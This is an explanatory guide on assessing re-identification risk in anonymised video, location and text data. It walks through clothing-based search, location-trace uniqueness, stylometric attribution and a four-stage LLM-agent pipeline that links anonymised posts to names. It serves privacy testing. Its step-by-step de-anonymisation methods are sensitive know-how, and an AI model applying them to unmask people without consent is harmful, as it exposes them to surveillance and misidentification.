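Search by description needs only words, such as "red coat, grey rucksack", rather than the clip of the person that the earlier methods require. Developers train two networks, one for pictures and one for text, on captioned pictures until a picture and its caption produce nearby vectors. The software then turns the description into a vector and lists the people whose pictures have the closest vectors.

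*AnomalyLMM* (2025) searches for people doing something unusual, such as falling over. A general retrieval model first uses the description to pick candidate pictures, then a large model that reads both images and text compares them with the wording in more detail. Research is also moving to descriptions in several languages, as in *Vision-Grounded Semantic Learning and Alignment for Scalable Multilingual Text-Based Person Retrieval* (2026), and to agents that search many cameras, as in *ARGOS* (2026).

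The outside data that could undermine an anonymity claim includes anything people remember. A neighbour who saw a woman leave home on Saturday may have no video of her but remember her red coat, her grey rucksack and roughly what time she left. Suppose 3% of a shop's 1,000 customers that day wear red coats and 8% carry grey rucksacks, and that the two are unrelated. About 2.4 customers would match both by chance over the day, or about 0.24 in any one hour if visits are spread evenly over ten hours. The neighbour could therefore usually pick her out with no other match.

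Rank-1 accuracy understates the risk from this attack. A person can look through the top 20 pictures in a minute, so the right one doesn't have to come first. An assessor should ask volunteers' colleagues to write down what they remember of the volunteers' clothes, use those descriptions to search the blurred footage, and record how many pictures a searcher has to look at to find the right person.

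### Products that track without faces

Police in the United States already use such tools, including Track, which is sold by the video-analysis company Veritone. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had used it since August 2024. Users specify body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing or accessories, and Track assembles a timeline of one person's appearances across videos. They can add footage from police body cameras, drones and YouTube. In 2025 it worked only on recorded video.

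Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the company designed Track for cases where faces are hidden or where "we're not allowed to track people's faces". At least a dozen US states limit face recognition, and Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) reports that some police forces turned to Track for that reason. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police use it in places with near-complete bans on face recognition, such as San Francisco and Oakland.

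Flock Safety, best known for number-plate cameras, sells a similar search. Its product page, *Flock FreeForm*, advertises plain-language queries such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", searches of cameras that other agencies or businesses share, and alerts when a possible match appears. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used Flock to search for people at least hundreds of times, once for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race, and some covered many hundreds of cameras. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the software now blocks some terms for race, ethnicity and religion, and that officers have no real way to judge how often the results are wrong. There is less evidence about shops. Flock markets FreeForm to them for preventing theft, but that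 doesn't show how many use it.

Both companies present the absence of face recognition as a privacy protection. Veritone advertises tracking across surveillance cameras "without using biometric data". Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told MIT Technology Review that the term is far from clearly defined. It usually means lasting features such as faces, gait and fingerprints, as opposed to clothes, but body size falls in between. Wessler's main objection is that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day, and that following that profile through many videos is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

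Nothing in the published accounts contradicts Veritone on faces. The rest of the claim is weaker, because the software does not rely on clothes alone. A Veritone manager told StateScoop (2024) that Track uses attributes such as height, and a spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search by it. Biometric Update's *Veritone buys Vision Semantics, gets Deloitte nod for growth* reports that the company's tracker grew out of a cross-camera matching tool. Such tools normally analyse the whole body.

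An assessor can test the claim that software looks only at clothes by having pairs of volunteers with different builds walk past the cameras, swap outfits and walk past again. Software that looks only at clothes will match each outfit to the wrong person. If it identifies the right person more often than chance would explain, it is using information about their bodies.

The footage would not be anonymous even if the software failed to recognise the body. Veritone also says that Track works without personally identifiable information, but the same page promises investigators a timeline of a person's "activities and associations across separate videos". The claim makes sense only if personal information means names and faces. An investigator who has the timeline can get the name from another source, such as a car's number plate or, as in the supermarket attack, the till. Slashdot's *Flock is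 Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* quotes an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, which found that a new Flock tool connects number plates to names, home addresses and relatives. Flock says the tool is still in testing, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*.

### The person in the black suit

The dispute is partly about what "identify" means. The EDPB gives the example of a street where only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. "Black suit, dog" would fit thousands of people across a whole city over a year, but it fits only one on that street at that moment. Somebody watching the live picture can pick that person out, follow them from camera to camera or send a guard over. The EDPB calls this identification, even though nobody has learned the person's name. By the same reasoning, a Flock alert for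 a cowboy hat and a blue shirt identifies the man it finds if nobody else in view matches that description.

The consultancy could object that the example concerns live video, and that nobody can send a guard to a woman who left the shop three weeks ago. The objection is serious, but how strong it is depends on what still connects the recording to her. If the shop's cameras are running and she still wears the red coat, staff who receive the consultancy's results could recognise her at the door and treat her differently. The till log also connects the recording to her, as does any neighbour who sees the footage. The objection would be much stronger if the consultancy had only one day of video, no till log and no contact with the shop. How the board's legal criteria settle such cases is a separate question.

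An assessor can easily measure uniqueness by choosing a moment in the blurred footage, noting a few visible details for each person and counting how many people share each combination, as for k-anonymity. For example, ten coat colours, four kinds of bag and three kinds of company (alone, with an adult, with a child) make 120 combinations. If all were equally common, about 72% of the people in a shop with 40 shoppers would have a combination nobody else there had. Many real shoppers wear black, which lowers the figure, but noting shoes or hair as well raises it.

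## Testing location traces

Suppose the supermarket chain also offers a shopping app that records the position of each customer's phone every half hour. The chain replaces each customer's name with a random code and gives the records to the consultancy. Researchers call the list of places and times for each code a location trace.

### Uniqueness

The usual test measures how often a few points, each a place and a time, are enough to single out one person's trace. The tester picks a random person in the data, picks a few of that person's points at random, and checks how many people in the data were at all of them. If only one person was, the points single out that trace. The share of people for whom this happens is the uniqueness of the data, which many papers call "unicity". It rises with the number of points, so a uniqueness figure can't be interpreted without that number.

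Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues made the best-known measurement in 2013, using 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records listed the hour and which of 6,500 antennas was used. Four random points were enough to single out 95% of the people, as *Urban Mobility* (2022) recounts.

A made-up example shows why so few points are enough. Suppose 40 app users were in the same half-kilometre square at 8:30 on Monday, and one of them is the target. If each of the other 39 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being in the target's square at 19:00 on Tuesday, the chance that none of them was there is 0.999 to the power of 39, or about 96%. Real neighbours take the same trains and shop in the same places, so their chance of coinciding is higher. Even so, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) found in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* that one point from GPS records singled out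 about 13% of 100,000 people in Japan, two points about 97%, and three points nearly everybody.

### Whether a large population protects people

Some researchers have argued that so many location traces are unique only because the datasets are small. A national phone network has far more than 1.5 million customers. The privacy researcher El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

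His method assumes that everybody in the full population either has a unique trace or shares it with exactly one other person, a twin. In a sample, a person with a twin looks unique whenever the twin is missing. If the sample holds a fifth of the population, four out of five sampled people with twins look unique. The method therefore estimates uniqueness in the population as 1 − (1 − uniqueness in the sample) × (population ÷ sample size). For a sample that holds a tenth of the population and is 90% unique, the estimate is close to zero.

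Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, checked this method on three months of phone records from a million people. In a random sample of 200,000, two points singled out 86% of people. The method predicts 30% for the full million (1 − 0.14 × 5), but the measured figure was 69%. They also proved that the method always returns the lowest value that the sample allows.

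Uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. With three points, it fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million, and with four points it was still 98% at a million. To estimate uniqueness in larger populations, Farzanehfar and colleagues built a statistical model of when people use their phones, how often, and how they divide their time among places. With it, they estimated four-point uniqueness at 93% for 60 million people.

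That figure is a sixtyfold extrapolation from data on about one million people. The paper also gives a safer lower bound, based on its proof that the curve flattens as it falls. A straight line continuing the decline measured near one million must therefore stay below the true curve. The line loses about 1.3 percentage points per extra million people and reaches 22% at 60 million. With five location points, the same bound is 87%. The proof treats people's traces as independent of one another, which is not quite true of couples and families who travel together.

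*There goes Wally* (Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2018) measured uniqueness directly in one day of records from a European phone network with more than 30 million users. Three or four points within the day singled out one trace among tens of millions. One reason a single day was enough is that these records were much denser than de Montjoye's. The network logged an average of 279 events per person per day, and only about 1% of them were calls and texts.

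A large population alone protects hardly anyone whose phone often reports its location. Sparse records protect people better. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) reports that in phone data from Shenzhen, China, four location points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points never raised the share much above 80%. Only 37% of mobile users there made calls frequently, compared with 80% in the United States.

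Uniqueness falls slowly as the data gets coarser. When Pyrgelis and colleagues made the time steps 12 times longer, or the areas 25 times coarser, the chance of a unique match fell by a factor of four at most. A reduction that large would bring a release with 92% uniqueness down to 23%, but the consultancy would have lost most of the detail it wanted. People are also easier to single out if they move around a lot, or if the leaked points are at unpopular places rather than busy ones.

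### What the attacker has to know

As with the Netflix records, finding a unique trace does not reveal whose it is. De Montjoye and colleagues drew their four points from the traces themselves, but a real attacker has to get them from outside sources, such as a receipt, a post tagged with a place, a colleague's memory, or software's guess at where a photograph was taken. Those points also have to match the hour and square recorded in the released data.

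Barth-Jones's objection to the Weld case applies here too. Suppose the app covers one resident in twenty and three people in the city share a certain pair of home and work squares. If only one of them uses the app, that person's trace looks unique in the data but fits all three. The objection is much weaker when the data shows the exact building, because few people share both a home building and a workplace.

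Home and work deserve special attention because an attacker can infer them from the trace. A receipt or a sighting helps an attacker find the trace of a known person, but home and work let the attacker start with a nameless trace and look up who lives at one address and works at the other.

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB describes a company that receives precise location data from an app, deletes the direct identifiers and arranges the rest into 24-hour tracks. Every weekday, one user is in a particular residential building until 08:00 and again from 20:00, and in a particular commercial building from 09:00 to 17:00. Anyone reading the tracks can infer that user's home and work addresses and add them to the record. The board calls this inference "meaningful and specific", which is its test for a breach of No Inference, one of the three anonymity criteria.

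How many people have a home and workplace in common with nobody else depends on the scale of the map. Mishra and colleagues took each person's most frequent square at night as home and the most frequent one in office hours as work. The pair was unique for about 68% of the 100,000 people. Adding one more regular place raised the share to 91%, and adding two raised it to 98%. (They also give 68% as the share of distinct home-and-work pairs that belong to one person. The two figures cannot both be right, because if 68% of people have a pair to themselves, then at least 81% of the pairs have a single owner. The share of people appears in two of their calculations, so it is probably the correct one.)

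The figure is much lower for phone antenna data. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* (2015) cites Zang and colleagues, who found that an attacker with home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from their two busiest antennas. Antenna data is less precise than GPS, which can pick out a house, because an antenna in a city covers many homes.

### Hiding the map, the dates or the codes

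Mishra and colleagues recovered the real places and dates behind YJMob100K, the Japanese dataset. To protect privacy, its publishers had replaced coordinates with cells in a 200 by 200 grid and dates with day numbers from 0 to 74.

To identify the city, they compared the distribution of people in the grid with public population figures for Japan's ten largest cities, trying every flip and quarter turn. Nagoya matched almost perfectly once they had undone a flip and a rotation. To identify the dates, they sorted days into working and non-working by the shape of the morning and evening peaks. Five days off fell outside weekends, one of them on a Tuesday. When they checked these against Japanese public holidays from 2015 to 2024, only a start date of 15 September 2019 fit all five. That made the Tuesday the holiday for the emperor's enthronement. With the same start date, day 27, when activity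 collapsed, was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

The researchers stopped there and named nobody, for ethical reasons. But anyone who repeats their steps can look up a real address at a real hour in the data, and can then use any outside data about Nagoya from those weeks to try to identify people.

Another common precaution is to drop the user codes and publish each trip separately. The trips then no longer form a trace, unless somebody can join them up again. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tried this on 1,408 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, and on a dataset of 182 people that Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia had collected. Their method needs no training and has three steps:

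1. It joins two trips if one starts soon after the other ended in the same place and no other trip could be the continuation.
2. It treats squares where trips begin in the morning or end in the evening as likely homes, and groups the trips that share one.
3. It merges groups that have rarely visited places in common, much as the Netflix attack gave extra weight to obscure films.

Ströbl and Kapp describe the remaining risk as significant, though it varied a lot between people. Those who often went to places that few others visited were the most exposed. Cutting 100 to 300 metres off both ends of each trip, as some cycling and fitness apps allow, did not reliably help. The study showed only linking, and its groups were small, but a consultancy that could rebuild the traces would again be in the position described in the board's example.

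### Models that learn routines

Unlike the methods so far, which use either a handful of points or fixed rules, a learned model can use a person's whole routine. *TraceHiding* (2025), a paper on removing the influence of people's movement data from trained models, defines the task as matching a nameless trace to one person in a fixed set of known users. The model assigns each user a probability, and the most probable user is the answer. To train it, the attacker needs earlier traces sorted by person.

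The supermarket might change its customers' codes every month to try to stop anyone following a customer for longer than that. If the consultancy has January's traces sorted by code, it can train a model on them and use the model to match the February traces to the January codes.

In *GCN-TULHOR*, Gupta, Tran and colleagues (2025) divide the map into hexagons and train a neural network that accounts for how people travel between them. They trained it on earlier movements and tested it on later ones, as an attacker would have to. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each person and averages over people, so somebody with ten trips counts as much as somebody with a thousand. Given the same visits, their model scored 9 to 44 percentage points above the best competing neural network. It also beat the language models they tried.

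The best traditional classifiers came much closer to the new model, and in some tests matched it. An assessor can therefore start with an ordinary classifier, which takes little computing power, and should not assume that only an attacker with the newest AI could re-identify people from location traces. The gaps between models do not measure what share of a city's app users an attacker would find.

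The task is also a closed test, like the gait benchmarks. If a customer installed the app in February, the model still matches that trace to someone from January.

### Location data on sale

Journalists have used the attack to identify people by name, with data that anybody could get. *Targeting the EU* (2025), an investigation by the German news site netzpolitik.org with newsrooms in four countries, used free samples that data brokers give out to advertise their subscriptions. Two of the samples held about 278 million phone locations in Belgium. Apps had collected the locations, supposedly for advertising, and the files had no names or addresses.

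Each location came with an advertising ID, the code that Google and Apple give every phone. The data was therefore pseudonymised, and the ID linked each phone's locations without further analysis. The reporters could see 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament. A single device's locations clustered at a home and a workplace. The reporters could often find the resident's name on the doorbell of a detached house, and sometimes in a telephone directory or on the resident's own website.

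This way, they found the home addresses of five people who work or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior posts. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their home, their workplace and their movements in Brussels. Some of the others spoke only briefly or not at all, so nobody can calculate the attack's precision. The sample was also patchy. A digital-rights campaigner gave the reporters her advertising ID, and they found only one location for her, but the data on a journalist at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* showed where he lived and where he had been on holiday. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how a reporter at the same paper traced a colleague in free data that covered only two weeks of 2025.

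The reporters named only five people from as many as 2.6 million advertising IDs, some of them probably fake, but they were not trying to name everyone. The EDPB counts a technique as successful even if it works against a single person in a large dataset. Looking up who lived at each address was the slow part, and the board expects AI to speed up that kind of work wherever the sources are public.

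### Testing a release with volunteers

The chain can run the same tests on its own app data with customers who consent. Each volunteer provides what an attacker might plausibly have: a few receipts, a tagged post, a colleague's recollection of where they were last Tuesday, and their home and work addresses. The assessor should leave any mistakes in the recollections, because published uniqueness figures are calculated as if every point were exact. As in the gait test, the assessor should also remove the traces of about a third of the volunteers, so that they have no match, without telling whoever runs the search.

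The assessor should run the search once with the remembered points and once with home and work alone. If the chain plans to change the codes or split the traces by day, the assessor should also test whether the separated traces can be joined again. Shop staff make poor volunteers because they share a workplace with dozens of colleagues, which would make them look harder to identify than customers. The volunteers should include some people who live outside town or travel a lot, and the assessor should report their results separately.

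## Testing text for writing style

Suppose the supermarket chain asks its 2,000 employees every year what they think of their work, deletes the names and posts the comments on its internal website as "anonymous". A manager who wants to know who wrote a comment can compare it with years of signed emails. Some comments contain facts that point to one person, such as newborn twins or a broken leg. Even a comment without such facts shows how its writer uses words and punctuation.

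### How style identifies an author

Some of the best evidence of who wrote a text is in words that have little to do with its subject. Arvind Narayanan explains in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that people use "since" and "because" in different proportions, for example, though the two are nearly interchangeable. Older software counts hundreds of such habits in function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "but"), punctuation, spelling, and the length and shape of sentences. Wang (2026) reports in *Authorship identification under domain shift* that software from 2008 picked the right author out of 50 more than 90% of the time, given a few thousand words by each.

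Newer systems train a neural network to turn texts into vectors, as gait and clothing software does with pictures. Nobody chooses the features, so it is hard to tell whether the vector captures style or something else that one person's texts share. A general-purpose language model needs no such training. The attacker can show it samples by each candidate and ask which best match the text, or ask who wrote the text without showing any samples.

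### One attribution, step by step

This invented survey comment has exactly 50 words:

> The new rota is late again, which surprised nobody. I asked in March; I asked again in May. Nobody minds working Sundays whilst the pay is fair, but the swaps are a mess, and the people who complain get the early shifts. I have stopped asking and started looking elsewhere.

The manager suspects Anna or Ben and has emails from both. A simple method, adapted from one that John Burrows published in 2002, has four steps:

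1. Count how often the comment uses each chosen feature per 100 words. "The" appears five times in 50 words, which makes 10.
2. Do the same for each candidate's emails.
3. Take the difference between the comment and the candidate, and divide it by the standard deviation of that feature among all staff. A difference then counts for more if employees hardly vary on that feature.
4. Average the results. The candidate with the lowest average is the best match.

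| Feature, per 100 words | Comment | Anna | Ben | Standard deviation among staff | Distance to Anna | Distance to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| "I" | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "and" | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| semicolons | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | | | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The method picks Anna. But if the writer had typed a full stop instead of the semicolon, Ben's average would drop to 1.25 while Anna's stayed at 1.5, and the method would pick Ben. Fifty words are too few for counts like these to be stable. The method also always picks one of the candidates, even if somebody else wrote the comment.

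Longer texts make the task much easier for newer systems too. In *AuthBench* (2026), the best model on the longest texts put a correct answer in its top five nearly three times as often as the best model on the shortest texts.

### The first internet-scale test

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested the older kind of software on 100,000 blogs. They removed three posts from a blog and had the software match them to the blog's remaining posts. It ranked the right blog first about 20% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 tries for random guessing. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, the figure rose to 30–35%.

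When the software could decline to guess, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, and it still identified about 10,000 of the 100,000 authors, according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). However, this was a closed test, in which the true author was always among the candidates, and it matched posts with others from the same blog. Posts from a gardening blog share a subject as well as a style, so the software may have partly relied on the subject.

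### Topic or style?

Most authorship tests risk confusing subject with style. Software trained to match texts by the same person will use any feature that helps, and subject is often easier to match than style. Wang describes an experiment in which a program that counts three-character sequences lost more than half its accuracy when the researchers swapped the kinds of text used for training and testing. Even the use of function words can depend on the subject, as in articles by two Greek newspaper writers, where four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the topic.

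The best-known attempts to control for topic come from PAN, a workshop series that began in 2007. Research teams submit software, and the organisers run it on texts the teams have not seen. Several tasks asked whether the same person wrote two texts. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the software rates a random pair of texts by one author as more alike than a random pair by different authors. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect software gives 1.

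The texts in the 2020 test were fan fiction, meaning stories that fans write about existing characters. According to *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification*, every author and topic in that test also appeared in the training data. The 2021 test used only new authors and topics, and *Feature Vector Difference based Authorship* (2021) still reports scores of 0.967 and 0.972 for its two models.

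Those scores don't prove that style alone is enough, because a "new" topic can closely resemble an old one. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) deals with this problem, known as topic leakage. Wang reports from that paper that a model using only content words, and so hardly any style, reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark labelled "cross-topic".

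PAN's 2023 task, described by Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues (2023) in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023*, was stricter. It used emails, essays, interviews and speech transcripts by 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22, with names and places replaced by tags. The training texts came from half of these people and the test texts from the other half, and every pair combined two different types of text. Stamatatos and colleagues call the results "quite low", and a simple program that compares four-character sequences did nearly as well as the neural networks. Wang gives the AUC of one neural system as 0.53, hardly better than guessing, although its design resembled those of the most successful entries.

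So when topic, names and type of text all changed, the software of 2023 had little left to use. Attackers do better when only the topic is constant. *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which software had to find the points in a document where the author changed. The hardest documents consisted of sentences from Reddit on a single topic and in similar styles. The best team reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.830, compared with 0.453 for always answering "no change". This is evidence that software can link sentences within a document written by a handful of people, but it is little evidence that software can name them.

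PAN has no comparable results for the newest language models. Its organisers replaced the authorship verification task in 2024 with one on detecting AI-written text, as Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of PAN 2026*.

The topic confound matters a great deal for claims that software recognises style, but less for the employee. If Anna complains about the rota in signed emails and again in the survey, a manager can match the subject, and she is as exposed as if software had recognised her style. A test with separate topics shows how much risk remains for people who write about something new.

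### What language models can do

How well a language model identifies a text's author depends on the information it has about the candidates. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews a 2024 study in which Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had one sample text by each of ten candidates. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), Google's open model Gemma had only anonymous labels for the candidates and no sample texts, and it did little better than guessing.

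Models that have read a candidate's work during training don't need writing samples to identify that person. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Their main test set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 named 49%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

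For 2,000 of the reviews, they also gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers.

| Model and texts | Candidate pool | What the model had about each candidate | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, film reviews and blogs (2024) | 10 | one sample text | about 85% | 10% |
| Gemma (2026) | 3 | an anonymous label | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemma (2026) | 15 | an anonymous label | 8.0% | 6.7% |
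| Fable 5.2, conference reviews (2026) | 3,672 | a name | 76.1% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5.2, same reviews (2026) | anyone | nothing | 55.4% | close to 0% |

Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score using it was 84.1%. Fable 5.2 therefore named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found.

Fable 5.2 also identified writers more often when the text was longer. Again without a list of candidates, it named the writer for 14% of 29 new short stories under 500 words and 43% of 30 stories over 4,000 words.

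Journalists had noticed the ability months earlier. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, and also from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years before. Given the column, ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom the same model recognised from 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, though it needed 1,441 words of an old unpublished piece.

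Such trials are anecdotal, and the results change with the model. *Claude knows who you are* reports that Opus 4.7 could also name its author, a blogger who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. His follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, refused far more often and never got his name right. Later results from Desai and colleagues suggest that this gap was temporary.

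Their tests also offer some evidence that knowing who works on a subject explains only a small part of the result. For 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 received only five keywords and had to name two researchers who work on the subject. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model received the full text and had to name the author. But a full paper contains clues besides style, such as its citations, and authors often cite themselves. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest.

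### Well-known and ordinary writers

The conference reviewers were researchers, and most had probably published papers that were in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues found that this kind of exposure matters most in identifying an author. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for people with none. For new stories, it named the right author every time when the writer had over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the time when the writer had no profile there.

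A model's rating of how well it knows a person's name, from 0 to 3, is a good predictor of whether it can identify that person from their writing. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of conference reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0. An assessor can use this rating as an easy first check, because it requires only the names of the people in the release, not their texts.

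Most supermarket employees would score 0, which protects them against a stranger who has only the comment. This protection may shrink. When Fable 5.2 used maximum reasoning, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on Reddit users it had little prior knowledge of (only 19 accounts), and from 0% to 8% on users it had none of. Nor does a score of 0 protect employees against their manager, who can compare the comment with their emails without relying on the model's prior knowledge. For ordinary people, this comparison with known samples is the attack to test.

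### When the software names the wrong person

Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names. Claude failed to identify one friend from her messages in a group chat, but it guessed two of her close friends from the same chat, including Piper. It also mistook one friend's writing for another's. Piper thinks this happens because people pick up habits from those around them. If she is right, wrong answers will tend to name the real writer's colleagues, against whom an accusation would sound plausible.

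Large pools of candidates produce many false matches even with good software. Suppose a program recognises 80% of true matches and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones, and a manager runs it on the emails of all 200 employees of one store. It will flag about ten innocent people, and it will flag the real writer four times out of five. Any one person it flags has about a 7% chance of being the writer.

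A list of candidates can also force a wrong answer. In the test with 3,672 names, Desai and colleagues told the model to choose from the list, but about 318 of the 2,000 reviews came from people who were not on it. Any name the model gave for those reviews belonged to someone who had not written them.

Models make fewer errors when they are highly confident, but they still make some. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, and DeepSeek did so in 5.1%. At those rates, 10,000 comments would lead to about 30 confident misidentifications by Fable 5.2 and about 510 by DeepSeek.

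The reasons a model gives for naming a writer are also poor evidence. Desai and colleagues had 5,414 factual claims from such explanations checked, and 95.9% were correct. But a claim can be true of the writer without being what led the model to the name, and Piper found that Claude's reasons were often nonsense even when it had named her correctly.

Someone could also forge text to make another person appear to be its author. Given only their usernames and the forum, Opus 5.5 wrote Reddit comments in the style of 166 users it was very familiar with and could identify. When later asked who had written the imitations, it named the targeted user for 74 of them.

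Published cases of people harmed by a wrong attribution are scarce, and the nearest one concerns AI authorship. In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation failed and the story won, but the writer first had to face the accusation in public. An employee whose manager privately and wrongly decides that she wrote an anonymous comment may be worse off, because she may never learn why her shifts changed and can hardly prove that she didn't write it.

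### Testing a release with consenting writers

The chain can test its survey with employees who agree to take part. The ICML study is a good model for handling the data. One researcher, who had chaired the conference's programme, ran every test on the reviews himself. The model providers did not receive the reviewers' identities, and he and his colleagues published only totals. In the chain's test, no manager should see an individual's result.

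Each volunteer writes a comment for the test and supplies signed emails. To separate style from topic, all volunteers should answer the same question, and the emails should be about other subjects. Wang recommends designs of this kind, in which different people write within one conversation and the same people write in several genres. The assessor should then repeat the test with emails on whatever subjects the volunteers normally write about, since a real manager would have those. The difference between the two results shows how much topic helps to identify the writers.

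The pool should match what an attacker would know. If the release says which store a comment came from, the pool might be 40 people. Otherwise it is all 2,000. A test with 60 volunteers cannot measure accuracy among 2,000 employees, but the assessor can run pools of 10, 20, 40 and 60 to see how quickly accuracy falls as the pool grows. As in the earlier tests, about a third of the volunteers should have no emails in the pool.

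If the release gives each employee a code, an attacker can join all of an employee's comments into one longer text, so the assessor should test single comments and joined ones separately. The assessor should also report separate results for volunteers with a body of published writing, such as a union officer who blogs.

A model's refusal to answer does not show that a text is safe. Fable 5.2 refused to answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when accessed through one Anthropic product, but for only 14 when accessed another way. The assessor should run several models several times each, because Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for only a third of the comments. The assessor must not use the volunteers' own accounts, because Desai and colleagues once saw a tool quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

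If no model identifies any of the 60 volunteers, the true re-identification rate could still be as high as 5%. Among 2,000 employees, that would be 100 people.

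## Testing text for what it reveals to agents that search the web

Suppose the supermarket chain interviews 100 regular customers about how they shop, deletes names and addresses from the transcripts and publishes the rest for researchers. Very few of these customers have written enough online for a model to recognise their style, but they talk about their jobs, families and weekends, and a language-model agent can search the web for whatever they mention.

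### How ordinary facts narrow the field

One invented customer says that she works nights in the laboratory of the town's hospital, sings in a choir and helped a primary school set up beehives last spring. The hospital employs 800 people, 40 of them in the laboratory. If one adult in 40 sings in a choir, and laboratory staff are no different, about one of her 39 laboratory colleagues will too. The school thanked six beehive volunteers by name in its newsletter, and only one of them appears on the hospital's staff page.

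In a plain-language account of their study, Lermen and colleagues give a city, a job, a conference and a niche hobby as examples of indirect identifiers.

The attack on the Netflix data also combined small details, but it compared columns of film titles, ratings and dates. An interview has no such columns. The customer might say "I look after the blood samples" while the staff page says "biomedical scientist", and software that compares words would find nothing in common. Somebody had to read both, guess that they matched and check. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, describe this need for expertise, purpose-built programs and manual checking as a practical barrier that agents now weaken. An agent can recognise that the two phrases describe the same job, and it can choose its next search based on what the last one found.

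Deleting every such detail would protect the customer but make the transcript less useful. Li and Li (2026) point out in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* that the weak clues an agent can cross-check also carry much of what makes a text worth analysing.

### From posts to a name in four stages

The simplest attack gives an agent the anonymised text and lets it search the web. For large collections, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline with four stages:

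1. **Extract.** A language model reads what an account has posted, skips remarks that reveal nothing about the writer, and summarises the rest as a short profile of places, work and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each profile into a vector and finds the candidates whose vectors are closest. This cuts a pool of thousands to a shortlist of 15 or 100.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target's and picks the likeliest. In some tests, a stronger model then checks that choice and can reject it.
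4. **Calibrate.** The pipeline estimates how trustworthy each match is, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones. Either the model gives a confidence score, or it compares the proposed matches two at a time, as in a tournament, and ranks them.

The last two stages matter because similar vectors are a poor sign that a match is right. In a test on Reddit, the closest vector belonged to the right person about 60% of the time, and the right person was among the closest 15 about 80% of the time. But when half the accounts had no match in the pool, ranking the results by similarity was barely better than chance at separating real matches from false ones. At 99% precision, search alone found 16.0% of users, search with reasoning found 20.3%, and all four stages found 38.4%.

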